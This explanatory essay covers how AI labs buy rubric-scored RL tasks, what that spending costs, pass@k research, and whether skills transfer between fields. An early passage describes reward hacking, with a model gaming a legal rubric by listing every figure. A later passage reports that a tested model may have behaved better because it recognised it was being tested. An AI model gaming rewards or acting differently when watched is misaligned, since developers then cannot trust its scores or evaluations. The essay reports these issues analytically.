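Unlike a mathematics problem, a legal memo has no answer that a program can check, so the expert writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached. One question in a medical benchmark from OpenAI concerns a neighbour who has become unresponsive. The model earns points for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria. The whole benchmark has nearly 50,000 criteria.

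The following rubric is invented, but it shows how the method works for a task like the one about the two companies.

| Criterion | Points available | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct maximum for the tanker company | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Gives the correct maximum for the energy company | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Uses the version of the contract that is in force | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Commits to one figure for each company | 1 | 1 | 1 |
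| Total | 10 | 8 | 6 |

Another model usually scores the attempts. If the average score for all attempts at this task is 7, training reinforces attempt A and discourages attempt B. Training only gives the model evidence that one of its own attempts was better than another, without ever showing it a perfect memo.

Training would probably expose a fault in this rubric. A model could list every figure in the files as a possible answer, losing one point for not committing to an answer but gaining seven for including the two correct numbers. Over thousands of attempts, a model that did this by accident would learn to do it regularly, which developers call reward hacking. To prevent it, the lawyer could give no points to an answer with more than one figure for either company.

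Checking only the outcome can also be too crude. A rubric for sending an email might test only whether the message arrived, but Aakash Sabharwal, Scale AI's head of engineering, says checking more than one action is important. Mercor looks for such faults by having the model attempt a task ten times and scoring the results. Automated checks and human reviewers then compare the scores with what the task was meant to reward. These checks matter because the training run may produce a hundred attempts, and the expert can't foresee all of them.

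Mistakes in this work can affect more than the task at hand. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says that Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments and that a single oversight in one of them can teach a model to pursue scores at the expense of what its developers want. He links some of the company's recent alignment incidents to faulty environments. Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at the AI company Cohere, objects more fundamentally that reinforcement learning optimizes for one reward and works poorly when several conflicting values have to coexist, as she told The Verge. A rubric avoids that difficulty only by fixing in advance how many points each value is worth.

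Rubrics also take a lot of labour. People who write them told The Verge that it is not unusual to spend ten hours or more on one, and that laboratories order tens to hundreds of thousands for a training run. At ten hours each, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours, or about a year's work for 500 people.

Foody argues that models can't take over this job, because an expert has to recognise mistakes that the model can't yet see. If the aim is to improve Anthropic's Fable, he says, Fable might get half of the criteria wrong, which is too unreliable for training. This argument favours his business, but he also concedes exceptions that go against his interests. Programs can check mathematics and much code. In cybersecurity, one model can attack a system while another defends it, so people are needed less for scoring. A weaker model can also learn from tasks that a stronger one has written.

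### Which tasks a model can learn from

A model learns nothing from a task that is too hard. Foody's rule of thumb is to let the model try the task 16 times. If every attempt fails completely, the model is unlikely to learn from the task. Ideally, one or two attempts succeed.

The reason is clearest when a task is scored only pass or fail. If all 16 attempts get the same score, the training program has no better attempt to reinforce. The table shows how often the attempts would include both passes and failures, assuming they are independent.

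| Chance of success on one attempt | All 16 fail | All 16 succeed | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | practically never | 2% |
| 1% | 85% | practically never | 15% |
| 5% | 44% | practically never | 56% |
| 50% | practically never | practically never | nearly always |
| 95% | practically never | 44% | 56% |
| 99% | practically never | 85% | 15% |

A rubric with many criteria spreads the scores out, so attempts tie less often and harder tasks become usable. On hard tasks, a better base model also produces fewer ties, which makes purpose-focused work more productive. If better pretraining raises the chance of success on a task from 1% to 5%, the task gives a useful comparison almost four times as often, even before the developer adds any new material.

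It also explains why the work has to continue. Once the model succeeds at a task 99% of the time, most attempts are wasted, and the developer needs a harder one. DePue says laboratories are already running short of hard tasks. Laboratories look for the model's remaining failures, and suppliers offer to help. Scale AI sells tests that show developers where their models are weak, hoping they will then buy data to fix those weaknesses.

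Foody expects the next tasks to be much longer. He says developers mostly haven't trained agents on work that takes over ten hours, and that they should start building tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. He also wants tasks to include simulated colleagues. When he asks people how much of their job involves dealing with others, most answer 60% or 70%, but he estimates that about 1% of tests measure this. His numbers are informal, but the gap is plausible because a spreadsheet is much easier to simulate than a colleague.

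### A model trained for professional work

Mercor tested the process on a small scale by training GLM 4.7, an existing model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 1,800 tasks from the same collection as the legal example. The computing cost about $500,000. The model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%.

That is more than a fivefold improvement for very little computing power by the standards of the field. The tasks probably cost far more than the computing. At the $2,000 Foody mentions for a legal task, 1,800 tasks would cost $3.6 million, about seven times as much as the computing. A company that already owned suitable tasks could get the improvement cheaply, but one that had to commission them would be paying mostly for experts' time.

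The result has serious limits. Mercor made both the training tasks and the test, and it sells this kind of training data. Foody didn't say in his talk how different the test questions were from the training tasks, or how much scores varied between runs. The trained model still failed on nearly three quarters of the corporate law test, so a law firm couldn't have relied on it. Foody also mentioned gains on some other tests, which bear on whether training for a purpose produces general ability.

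General models were improving in the meantime. By the time of the talk, Mercor had added GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 to its leaderboard and was repeating much of the training with K3. A customer who had paid for a specialised version of GLM 4.7 would have had to check whether that version was still better than a newer model without the extra training. But a customer who had kept the tasks could reuse them to train the newer model. Foody therefore describes data as often the part of a company's AI strategy that most sets it apart.

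### What the laboratories spend on data

Estimates of total spending are rough because the laboratories don't publish it. Investors and industry insiders gave The Verge figures of over $10 billion for 2025, with about five companies responsible for most of it. DePue, writing after Mercor's revenue had roughly quadrupled, estimates about $7 billion a year. His number covers only payments to suppliers, not the laboratories' own teams. The Verge's may include those teams, which could explain part of the difference.

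The suppliers' revenues provide a partial check. According to The Verge's article, in late 2025 Scale AI reportedly expected $2 billion for the year, while Mercor was taking in $500 million on an annual basis, Handshake $150 million and Micro1 $100 million. Surge AI had reportedly made more than $1 billion in 2024. These total under $4 billion, and Scale's share includes other products. For the total to reach $10 billion, either Surge would need to have grown enormously, or the many smaller suppliers and in-house teams would have to make up most of the rest. DePue's figure is easier to reconcile with these revenues, especially now that Mercor alone has grown to about $2 billion a year.

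Foody says certain frontier laboratories might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. The prices he gives range from $50 to $10,000 a task. At $2,000 each, one such customer would spend $1.2 billion a year. Two would spend more than Mercor's annual revenue, so either most of these tasks must cost less than $2,000 or orders of that size must be rare.

Even the higher estimate for the whole industry is slightly more than the $9 billion that OpenAI alone expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2025. DePue expects data spending to pass $100 billion a year by 2030, which is 14 times his starting figure. He calls growth of more than ten times "quite reasonable", but tenfold growth would bring the total to only $70 billion.

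Spending has also moved towards tasks. In February 2026, Chetan Rane of Scale AI said in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that more than half of the company's training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. This is good evidence that laboratories expect RL to work, but weaker evidence that it does, because they might have bought the same data to avoid falling behind each other.

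Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suggests that laboratories talk less about this spending than about data centres because investors have put money into the idea of a general intelligence that will need less and less human help. A growing bill for lawyers' and accountants' time doesn't fit that idea well.

### Equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan's comparison of loss with ability is the clearest published evidence that post-training can matter more than a better base model. He measures ability with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 reports these values from his post.

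| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5 had the best base model of the four from OpenAI, but o3 scored 12 points higher. The three Claude models gained 10.5 points within eight months while their loss stayed the same. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A developer with a good base model can expect at least a certain level of ability, but can't tell from the loss how far later training could raise that level.

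This is compatible with earlier research that linked loss closely to performance, such as Du and colleagues (2024). That research compared base models trained on the same data, whereas Kaplan compares finished products, some of which had been through large amounts of RL.

Good results with an unchanged loss could also be fairly cheap. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and was not a 10^26-operation model, according to a note that Willison (2025) quotes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 3.5 points higher than GPT-4.5, which came out in the same month. But Anthropic also told Mollick that future models would be much bigger, so it evidently didn't see the result as a reason to stop increasing size.

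These scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's scale and aren't interchangeable with Epoch AI's public scores. Both versions give Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130, but Epoch AI gives GPT-4o 128.8 and Claude Fable 5 162.5, while Anthropic's version gives them 127 and 169.9. One possible reason is that Anthropic tests Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the configuration available to the public. That could make Claude look better next to GPT, but it shouldn't affect a comparison between two OpenAI models.

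The advantage of RL also appears on the public index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a score of 146.8 for o3, which is 18 points above GPT-4o. The difference is 22 points on Anthropic's version. The two models' uncertainty ranges on the public index are far apart, so the ranking doesn't depend on Anthropic's methods.

The figures can't show how the two approaches would work together, because GPT-4.5 had a better base model than o3 but lacked o3's reasoning training.

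| | Without large-scale reasoning RL | With large-scale reasoning RL |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of about 0.90 | GPT-4o: 127 | o3: 149 |
| Loss of about 0.88 | GPT-4.5: 137 | no result from the same period |

If the two gains added up, a GPT-4.5 with o3's training would have scored 159. The true figure could be lower if both methods fix the same mistakes, or higher if a better base model learns more from each task. GPT-5.5 is the closest real model to that combination. Mowshowitz places its pretraining at about GPT-4.5's level, and its Pro version scored 161.7 on the public index in April 2026. But OpenAI had had another year to improve its post-training, and the comparison can't separate the effect of that work from the effect of the better base model.

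The index may also overstate how much RL helped ordinary users. Programming and mathematics suit RL because their results are easy to check, and benchmark designers favor them for the same reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on several measures sped up around when reasoning models appeared, but warns that AI may not have improved as much at tasks whose results are harder to verify. A 22-point gain could therefore include much progress in algebra and very little in drafting contracts.

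In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist adds evidence from timing. OpenAI's best score on the public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people attributed the second change to AI agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reasoning RL later. Two similar speedups at different times fit that explanation well but don't prove it, since Anthropic's base models were improving too.

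Better pretraining hasn't produced matching jumps in the index either. 机器之心 reports METR's observation that since early 2026 OpenAI's loss has been falling several times as fast as before, while its capability score hasn't accelerated nearly as much. Someone who used loss to predict ability would have underestimated progress in 2024 and overestimated it in 2026.

### Whether later training creates ability or draws it out

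DePue believes that purpose-built data has driven much of the past year's visible progress. He means carefully selected midtraining text and custom RL tasks and environments, with research teams devoted to them. His main evidence is that the leading models have become less alike. He argues that they used to resemble each other because laboratories had trained them on much the same internet. Now, he says, OpenAI is well ahead in mathematics and Anthropic in cybersecurity, which "isn't an accident". Rane also told Kantrowitz that he sees more divergence than a year earlier, as some laboratories concentrate on coding and others on business or consumer products.

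DePue also says that the subjects models do badly in are nearly always ones with little data on the web, because the data is private, expensive or unrecorded. He thinks frontier models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at software engineering if developers had equally good data for them. But developers can test a program automatically by running it, while somebody has to judge whether a legal argument is good, and more data wouldn't change that. The same number of legal tasks might therefore produce a smaller improvement.

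Pachocki describes the work after pretraining as "targeted elicitation". He writes that most techniques for particular abilities harness intelligence that comes from pretraining, even though AI development looks from a distance like a collection of such techniques. His best example is the series of mathematical results that followed OpenAI's switch to a better base model. OpenAI changed other things as well, but on DePue's account one would expect the breakthrough to follow better mathematical data, and he doesn't identify any.

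Foody's rule about 16 attempts somewhat supports Pachocki. If a model learns best from tasks it already solves occasionally, RL begins by making a rare success common. Mercor's legal result could be an example. Suppose GLM 4.7's original score of 4.7% was its chance of solving any given corporate law task in one attempt. It would have had a 54% chance of solving that task at least once in 16 attempts. Training to 26.6% would have made the model more reliable at something it could already do. But the tasks surely varied in difficulty. If the model could solve 4.7% of them every time and the rest never, a score of 26.6% would mean it had learned to do new things. Publishing the results of 16 attempts before and after training would help distinguish these cases.

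The difference between drawing out an ability and creating one also becomes less clear over many rounds of training. A task the model solves once in a thousand attempts is nearly useless for training at first. Practice on easier tasks may raise that to one in twenty, and then the model can learn from the harder task. After several rounds, it may reliably do what the base model almost never did. Pachocki could still call this elicitation, since each step builds on something the model could already do. But a developer without the tasks would never have seen the ability, however good its base model was.

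Practice on public text can't teach a model knowledge that the text doesn't contain. DePue writes about undocumented procedures that exist only inside companies or in people's heads. If a law firm has an unwritten rule about which version of a document counts as final, a model can learn it only if the firm writes it down or a lawyer builds it into a task and its scoring.

Midtraining complicates the dispute further, because extra code can lower the loss on OpenAI's test. If OpenAI collects that code to make its models better at programming, the resulting drop in loss comes from the targeted collection that DePue describes, but it appears in the measure that Pachocki uses for pretraining. Neither company has published enough about its data to show how large this effect is.

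The two accounts may explain different parts of recent progress. The lowest reported loss fell by similar percentages at OpenAI and Anthropic between early 2025 and late 2026, so better base models could account for much of their shared improvement. DePue's explanation accounts much better for why one company leads in mathematics and the other in cybersecurity. Mowshowitz also reads the loss chart as evidence that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came more from later training than from pretraining, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. However, much of that later training taught models to reason at length and wasn't confined to one profession.

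A model's size may affect what it gets from later training, according to Kaplan's figures. Of the four models post-trained together, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, showed the most misaligned behaviour in automated tests, scoring 3.19, and the largest, Fable 5.2, showed the least, scoring 2.67. Kaplan attributes this to stronger base models generalising better from alignment training. He calls the evidence preliminary because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

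Anthropic could use the same four models to address the dispute about ability. It has published losses and capability scores for two of them, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. If their post-training was similar, Fable's better base model accounts for its two-point lead in capability. The same figures for Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 would show whether a better base model has a similar effect over a wider range of sizes.

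## Whether training for a purpose produces general ability

In Mercor's experiment, training on 1,800 practice tasks made GLM 4.7 much better at corporate law. In the long run, it matters more whether such training also helps a model with work it wasn't trained on. If each new skill needs its own data, developers can work around a limit on general improvement by adding skills one at a time, but the limit remains. If the training does carry over to other work, enough of it would raise general ability and remove the limit.

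### Transfer and coverage

Transfer is improvement on one task from training on another. Coverage is the range of tasks a developer has trained the model on. A model that prepares tax returns well may have been trained on thousands of them, or it may be applying habits it learned from mathematics. A customer couldn't tell which, but the two would cost the developer very different amounts.

If a collection like Mercor's costs about $3.6 million, $100 billion would buy about 28,000 of them. If training on one kind of work doesn't improve a model at others, a developer needs a collection for every kind of work it wants the model to do, and a new one whenever the work changes. If each collection helped with nine other kinds of work as much as its own, the total cost would fall by 90%.

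Transfer can also be limited to closely related fields or extend to distant ones. Practice in algebra might help a model with geometry but not with contracts. To measure how far transfer extends, researchers leave a field out of training and compare the model's results in that field before and after. Outsiders can't do this with ChatGPT or Claude because they don't know which tasks the companies used in training. Most published experiments therefore use small models with public weights.

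The podcast presenter Rob Wiblin recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that reasoning models had led people in the industry to hope that RL on easily checked work would carry over to messier work. He gives this as part of the reason their excitement later wore off. Optimism soon returned. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* quotes the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who dismissed AI agents in October 2025 and wrote two months later that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". But laboratories had trained models heavily on programming, so his change of mind isn't evidence that skills had spread to other fields.

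### Ho's case for buying data

Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI to sell training data, is convinced that language models generalise poorly. He told Roytburg that even in programming, they can be extraordinarily good at one task and bad at a closely related one. He thinks this depends on how easy the results are to check. Work such as mathematical proof is easy to check, so laboratories have spent billions of dollars training models to do it, and models have improved fastest there.

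This pattern is his best evidence. If skills spread freely, years of training in mathematics and code should have improved related work too, including work that can't be checked automatically. But progress is easier to see where answers are right or wrong, so some improvement in messier work may have gone unmeasured. Some of that work may also be harder.

Ho then argues that existing datasets barely contain most skills that matter economically, and that recording people at work wouldn't be enough. "Most work is highly contextual and not easily encoded into a gradable environment," he writes, in a passage that The Decoder quotes. Suppose a recording shows a biologist analysing an experiment by removing three suspicious samples and then running a particular statistical test. If a model keeps the samples and chooses another test, the recording doesn't show whether that was a mistake or an equally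 good choice. Somebody has to judge the alternatives, which is much more work than recording the expert.

He concludes from this that scaling alone won't be enough and that laboratories will have to spend more than $100 billion on targeted data in the coming years. DePue expects them to spend that much in a single year. One of the first products from Ho's company covers the analysis of biological data, where he says even GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds only about 30% of the time.

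That 30% success rate doesn't show much about transfer unless we know how earlier models scored and what OpenAI trained on. If earlier models scored 5% and OpenAI had added no biology tasks since, the rise would be a striking case of transfer. But if OpenAI had trained on thousands of such tasks, 30% would suggest that even direct practice works slowly. Ho worked on this subject at OpenAI, so the company may well have had some relevant tasks.

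He also doubts that models will soon take over AI research, because they are bad at proposing experiments and at recognising which results matter. "You can't reason your way to phenomena," he told Roytburg. If he is right, the reasoning that models gain from mathematics wouldn't help them choose what to study. His new company will try to supply data for this kind of judgement, so he evidently thinks developers can train it once they have the right tasks.

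### Hunt's stronger claim

Adam Hunt, a researcher at Cambridge, goes further than Ho. On Ho's account, targeted training leaves unpractised skills unchanged, but on Hunt's it may damage them. Hunt argues that the newest models are becoming more specialised. According to The Decoder, he thinks they keep improving at programming and advanced mathematics while their simple logic and the quality of their language stagnate or even get worse.

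Hunt explains the broad ability of early language models as a side effect of their broad training text. A model trained on text about law, cooking and medicine could produce answers about each, which people mistook for general understanding. RL then improved performance in subjects with complete data and a clear signal of success, mainly code, while other subjects lacked both. So he attributes ability in both periods to what the training covered, first through web text and later through purpose-built tasks.

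Showing that basic skills are getting worse would require measurements over several model generations, with the same questions and settings, and The Decoder's account of Hunt's argument includes none. Hunt puts his confidence at only about 40%. If he means that as a probability, he thinks he is more likely wrong than right. He also accepts that developers might combine specialised models into something that resembles general intelligence. That would solve the customer's problem by covering many kinds of work, but new kinds would still need new training.

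### Ng on the work behind each skill

Andrew Ng, the founder of the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes a similar process but is more optimistic. In his letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he writes that progress became harder once developers had used nearly all the open information on the web. To improve a model in a niche within healthcare or finance, researchers now have to find or generate a lot of text on that niche, remove low-quality and duplicate text, and paraphrase the rest. Teaching a model to use a web browser takes even more work, because developers have to build many RL environments for a narrow set of tasks.

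Ng compares this with how people learn. People read a tiny fraction of the text that models do and practise far less on computers, yet they can handle a much wider range of tasks. He suggests that they may benefit from continuous feedback, better ways of representing what they see, and mechanisms that nobody yet understands. The comparison is good evidence that far more transfer is possible than current models achieve, but it doesn't show how much they achieve now.

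Ng thinks a low rate of transfer makes progress laborious, but he still expects it to be rapid. Models do generalise to a limited degree, and he thinks this will add to the steady gains from piecemeal work.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Dwarkesh, 2025) sees a contradiction in how laboratories spend their money. He describes a supply chain of companies that teach models to navigate a browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't.

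His dilemma leaves out the possibility that a laboratory expects models to learn on the job in three years but could still profit until then from selling one that uses Excel well. Practice on many kinds of office work might also teach a model to learn new kinds. But the spending suggests that laboratories don't think today's models transfer skills well enough to do without such training.

### What happens over many attempts

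Even within the subject a model practises, researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning (RL) gives it new abilities or makes it more reliable at things it could already do. Most of their experiments use RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer.

Their main measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

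1 − (1 − p)^k

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After RL, it solves A 80% of the time but never solves B.

| Attempts at each problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 40% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model is nearly four times as good. With a hundred attempts, the base model does much better, because it usually finds the rare solution to B and the trained model no longer finds it. The trained model is the better choice for someone who needs a single answer, though someone with an automatic checker and plenty of computing power might prefer the base model.

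Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossing throughout their experiments. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions on mathematics, and ran similar comparisons for code and for problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models solved more with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% as training continued, while pass@256 fell.

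A model given hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem might guess the answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working for the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had solved 25 of these, and it had used valid reasoning in at least one attempt for 24 of them. The curves also crossed on coding problems, where a program that passes all its tests is almost never a lucky guess.

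The team also tested whether the trained model was repeating itself. Making its output more random improved its results slightly, but the model still fell behind the base model. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made models more efficient at finding solutions they already had, and that the base model limited what they could solve. This is close to Pachocki's view that later training draws out abilities learned in pretraining.

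By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, outperformed its base model however many attempts each was given. So post-training can add abilities when the data contains solutions that the model would almost never have found itself. This supports Ho's and DePue's belief in better data, although the data here came from a stronger model rather than from human experts.

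### Longer training and harder problems

Yue and colleagues thought that more training, or tasks with several rounds of interaction, might change their result. In the same year, Liu and others reported in a paper on a method called ProRL that prolonged RL does expand what a model can solve. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) summarises their finding as the trained model staying ahead of its base even after many attempts. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that ProRL's gains were sustained on some difficult coding tasks and some unfamiliar kinds of task but plateaued on others. It suggests that such results depend on the base model, the task and the length of training.

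But more training isn't enough by itself. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the same problems 20 times. Between the fifth round and the last, its average single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

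Chen and colleagues blame repeated practice of problems that the model can already solve. During training, the model tried each problem eight times. One success in eight suggests that p is around 12.5%, so the model is practically certain to succeed within 256 attempts. Further practice can make the model more reliable at that problem but can't noticeably raise pass@256 on it, and it may push out rare solutions to other problems. Problems that the model already solved at least seven times out of eight made up 16% of the training at first and 64% by the end.

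The team then trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, and pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. This seems to contradict Foody's rule that a model can't learn from a task it always fails, but penalising wrong answers can make them less probable, which leaves more probability for other answers, including the right one.

Chen and colleagues also tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A fair number became solvable during ordinary RL, but the model stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before, so the overall score hid the gains. Some of these gains may have been luck, because a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. Testing the base model twice would show how many problems switch between solved and unsolved by chance.

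Other papers from 2026 propose ways to prevent the losses or exceed the base model's limit. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) presents a method that gets most of its advantage by protecting problems the base model rarely solves. The paper covers one model family and two mathematics benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) focuses on problems a model never solves, which give ordinary RLVR nothing to reward, and argues that a curriculum can take a model past its base model's limit. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, however, argues that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. That loss must occur on other problems, like B in the example, because raising p on one problem also raises the chance of solving it in any number of attempts.

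Part of the dispute comes from treating the base model's limit as fixed. A language model usually gives every possible token a nonzero probability, so in principle it could write any proof by chance. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that only realistic numbers of attempts matter. In practice, a "new" ability is one that has gone from almost never working to working sometimes. A developer with enough chips for a million attempts would set the limit in a different place from one with enough for only a hundred.

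### From one subject to another

These experiments mostly test a model on the kind of problem it practised. Yue and colleagues used what they call an out-of-domain test, but it was another collection of mathematics problems. Resolving the pass@k dispute would not show whether skills transfer to other domains. RL could add new abilities in mathematics that are useless elsewhere, or it could add none and still help widely, for example by making a model check its work more often.

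Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, measured both things in one experiment. They used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two independent searches. Others needed a chain of searches. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the model must first find the director's name. The team trained the model on 200 questions, then tested it on 100 new questions of each kind and on 100 mathematics problems without the tool. The table shows how many it solved at least once in 64 attempts.

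| Test | Before RL | After RL | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Chained searches | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |
| Mathematics, no practice | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL can add abilities when a task requires several dependent steps. The evidence from chained searches alone is weak. They produced five gains and one loss, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. Both kinds of search together produced ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. But the net gain is the same for both kinds, so the result doesn't show that RL helps more when the searches depend on each other.

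A comparison with imitation supports their conclusion better. The team trained another copy of the model to imitate written solutions to the same 200 questions. On chained searches, this copy solved 73 questions, fewer than the untrained model. The copy trained with RL solved nine questions that the imitation copy missed, and the reverse was true of one question. Copying a correct route evidently taught the model less than trying its own, which fits Ho's point about recordings of expert work. Examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did produce a gain, however, so the kind of example matters.

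The mathematics result measures transfer directly, and the number of solvable problems didn't change. But 200 search questions are very little practice, and answering a question about a film has little in common with algebra. The model might also have become more reliable at mathematics without solving any new problems, which this count can't show. The experiment is evidence against the idea that any RL transfers automatically to any subject, but it doesn't test the hope Wiblin describes, that large amounts of practice in mathematics and code would help with messier work.

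The survey is more relevant to that hope. It cites research in which the written reasoning that models learn through RLVR helped much less with general question answering than with problems that have checkable answers. It also cites a case in combinatorial optimisation, the search for the best of many possible arrangements, where a model improved by learning superficial shortcuts. A shortcut that works because of how one set of puzzles was built is unlikely to help with anything else.

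Evidence from frontier models is mostly anecdotal. An expert whom OpenAI paid to find its models' weaknesses told The Information that he could find three or four linguistics tasks a week that o3 failed, but only one or two that GPT-5 failed. Linguistics is far from programming, so the improvement could be transfer. But OpenAI was paying him to supply linguistics tasks, so it could just as well be coverage. The gains on other tests that Foody mentioned for GLM 4.7 could also be either, unless those tests needed skills that the model hadn't practised on the 1,800 tasks.

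### What a broad index can show

Capability indices combine results from many subjects, but they may not measure general ability directly. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its public index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year. DeepSeek's models allow a closer comparison, because the company trained its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as V3. V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and R1 scored 139.7 less than a month later.

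These gains show that reasoning training helps on more than one or two tests, but not how widely the benefit spreads. Suppose an index is the plain average of ten tests, four of them in mathematics and code. If a model gains 30 points on those four and nothing on the others, its average rises by 12, the same as if it had gained 12 points on every test. Epoch AI combines results in a more complicated way, but one number still can't show which subjects improved. It could also hide the decline that Hunt suspects if gains elsewhere were larger.

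Scores for models built for programming are also inconclusive. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex took the lead on the index in February 2026 with 156.2, so either its training helped in other subjects or the index gives programming a lot of weight. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 Code scored 150.5, compared with 151.0 for K2.6 two months earlier, and Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for the two overlap almost completely. Separate results for each subject, marked to show which subjects the developer had trained on, would be far more informative.

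### Results that would support each side

A developer could test the main question by training a copy of a base model heavily on mathematics and code, then measuring its work in fields it had not practised. For comparison, the developer would train a second copy on one of those fields. Suppose the base model scores 10% on tax work, the copy trained on mathematics 25%, and the copy trained on tax 40%. Practice in mathematics would then have brought half the benefit of direct practice. If the copy trained on mathematics scored 11%, Ho's case would be much stronger.

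| Measurement | If skills spread | If each skill needs its own data |
|---|---|---|
| Success in a field with no practice tasks | Rises as the model practises other fields | Stays about the same |
| Tasks needed to bring a new field up to a fixed standard | Fewer as the model masters more fields | About the same for every field |
| Simple skills that nobody practises | Improve, or at least hold steady | Hold steady, or get worse if Hunt is right |

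The developer should report pass@k for small and large numbers of attempts, because a rise in pass@1 alone could mean that the model had become more reliable at tax problems it could already solve. The amount of practice also matters, because gains that don't spread after 200 tasks might still spread after a million.

The number of tasks needed for each new field may be the easiest thing to track, since labs and their suppliers already record what they order and how scores change. A better base model could also lower that number, so the comparison has to keep the base model fixed. If a model that had learned law, finance and medicine needed a tenth as many tasks to learn accounting as one that hadn't, targeted training would be producing general ability. If the tenth profession took as many tasks as the first, Ho's $100 billion would buy a long list of skills without making the next one cheaper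 to add.

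## The argument that text leaves something out

Ho thinks labs can make up for poor generalisation by buying more practice tasks. Other critics of language-only training doubt that any amount of text would be enough, because they think text lacks something that intelligence needs or that models learn from it in the wrong way.

The critics' arguments are easier to tell apart if we imagine a model that predicts all existing text as well as possible, including passages its developer kept out of training. This model would be formidable, because it would often have to work out a proof to predict the next line, and it might need chemistry that nobody has written down to predict the next entry in a table of melting points. The critics think it would still lack at least one of four things.

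| What may be missing | What the ideal predictor still couldn't do | What might supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Detail about the physical world | Load a dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen | Video, sensors and physical action |
| Skill that nobody wrote down | Follow a law firm's unwritten rule about which draft is final | Recordings, or tasks that experts build |
| Ideas with no precedent in language | Propose the principle behind general relativity, if its text ended in 1907 | Simulations in which the model can intervene |
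| An efficient way of learning | Pick up a new job as fast as a teenager | A different training method |

A developer could write out a photograph as a list of numbers and call it text, so the dispute is about what the data describes rather than its format.

### What a child sees

Yann LeCun makes the best-known argument that text leaves out too much about the physical world. He used to be Meta's chief AI scientist and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a startup building an alternative to language models. He points out that a ten-year-old can clear a table and fill a dishwasher without training, and that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours. AI systems that pass the bar exam can do neither. He thinks this is because people have already learned how the world behaves by watching it, and text records too little of the world to teach a model the same thing.

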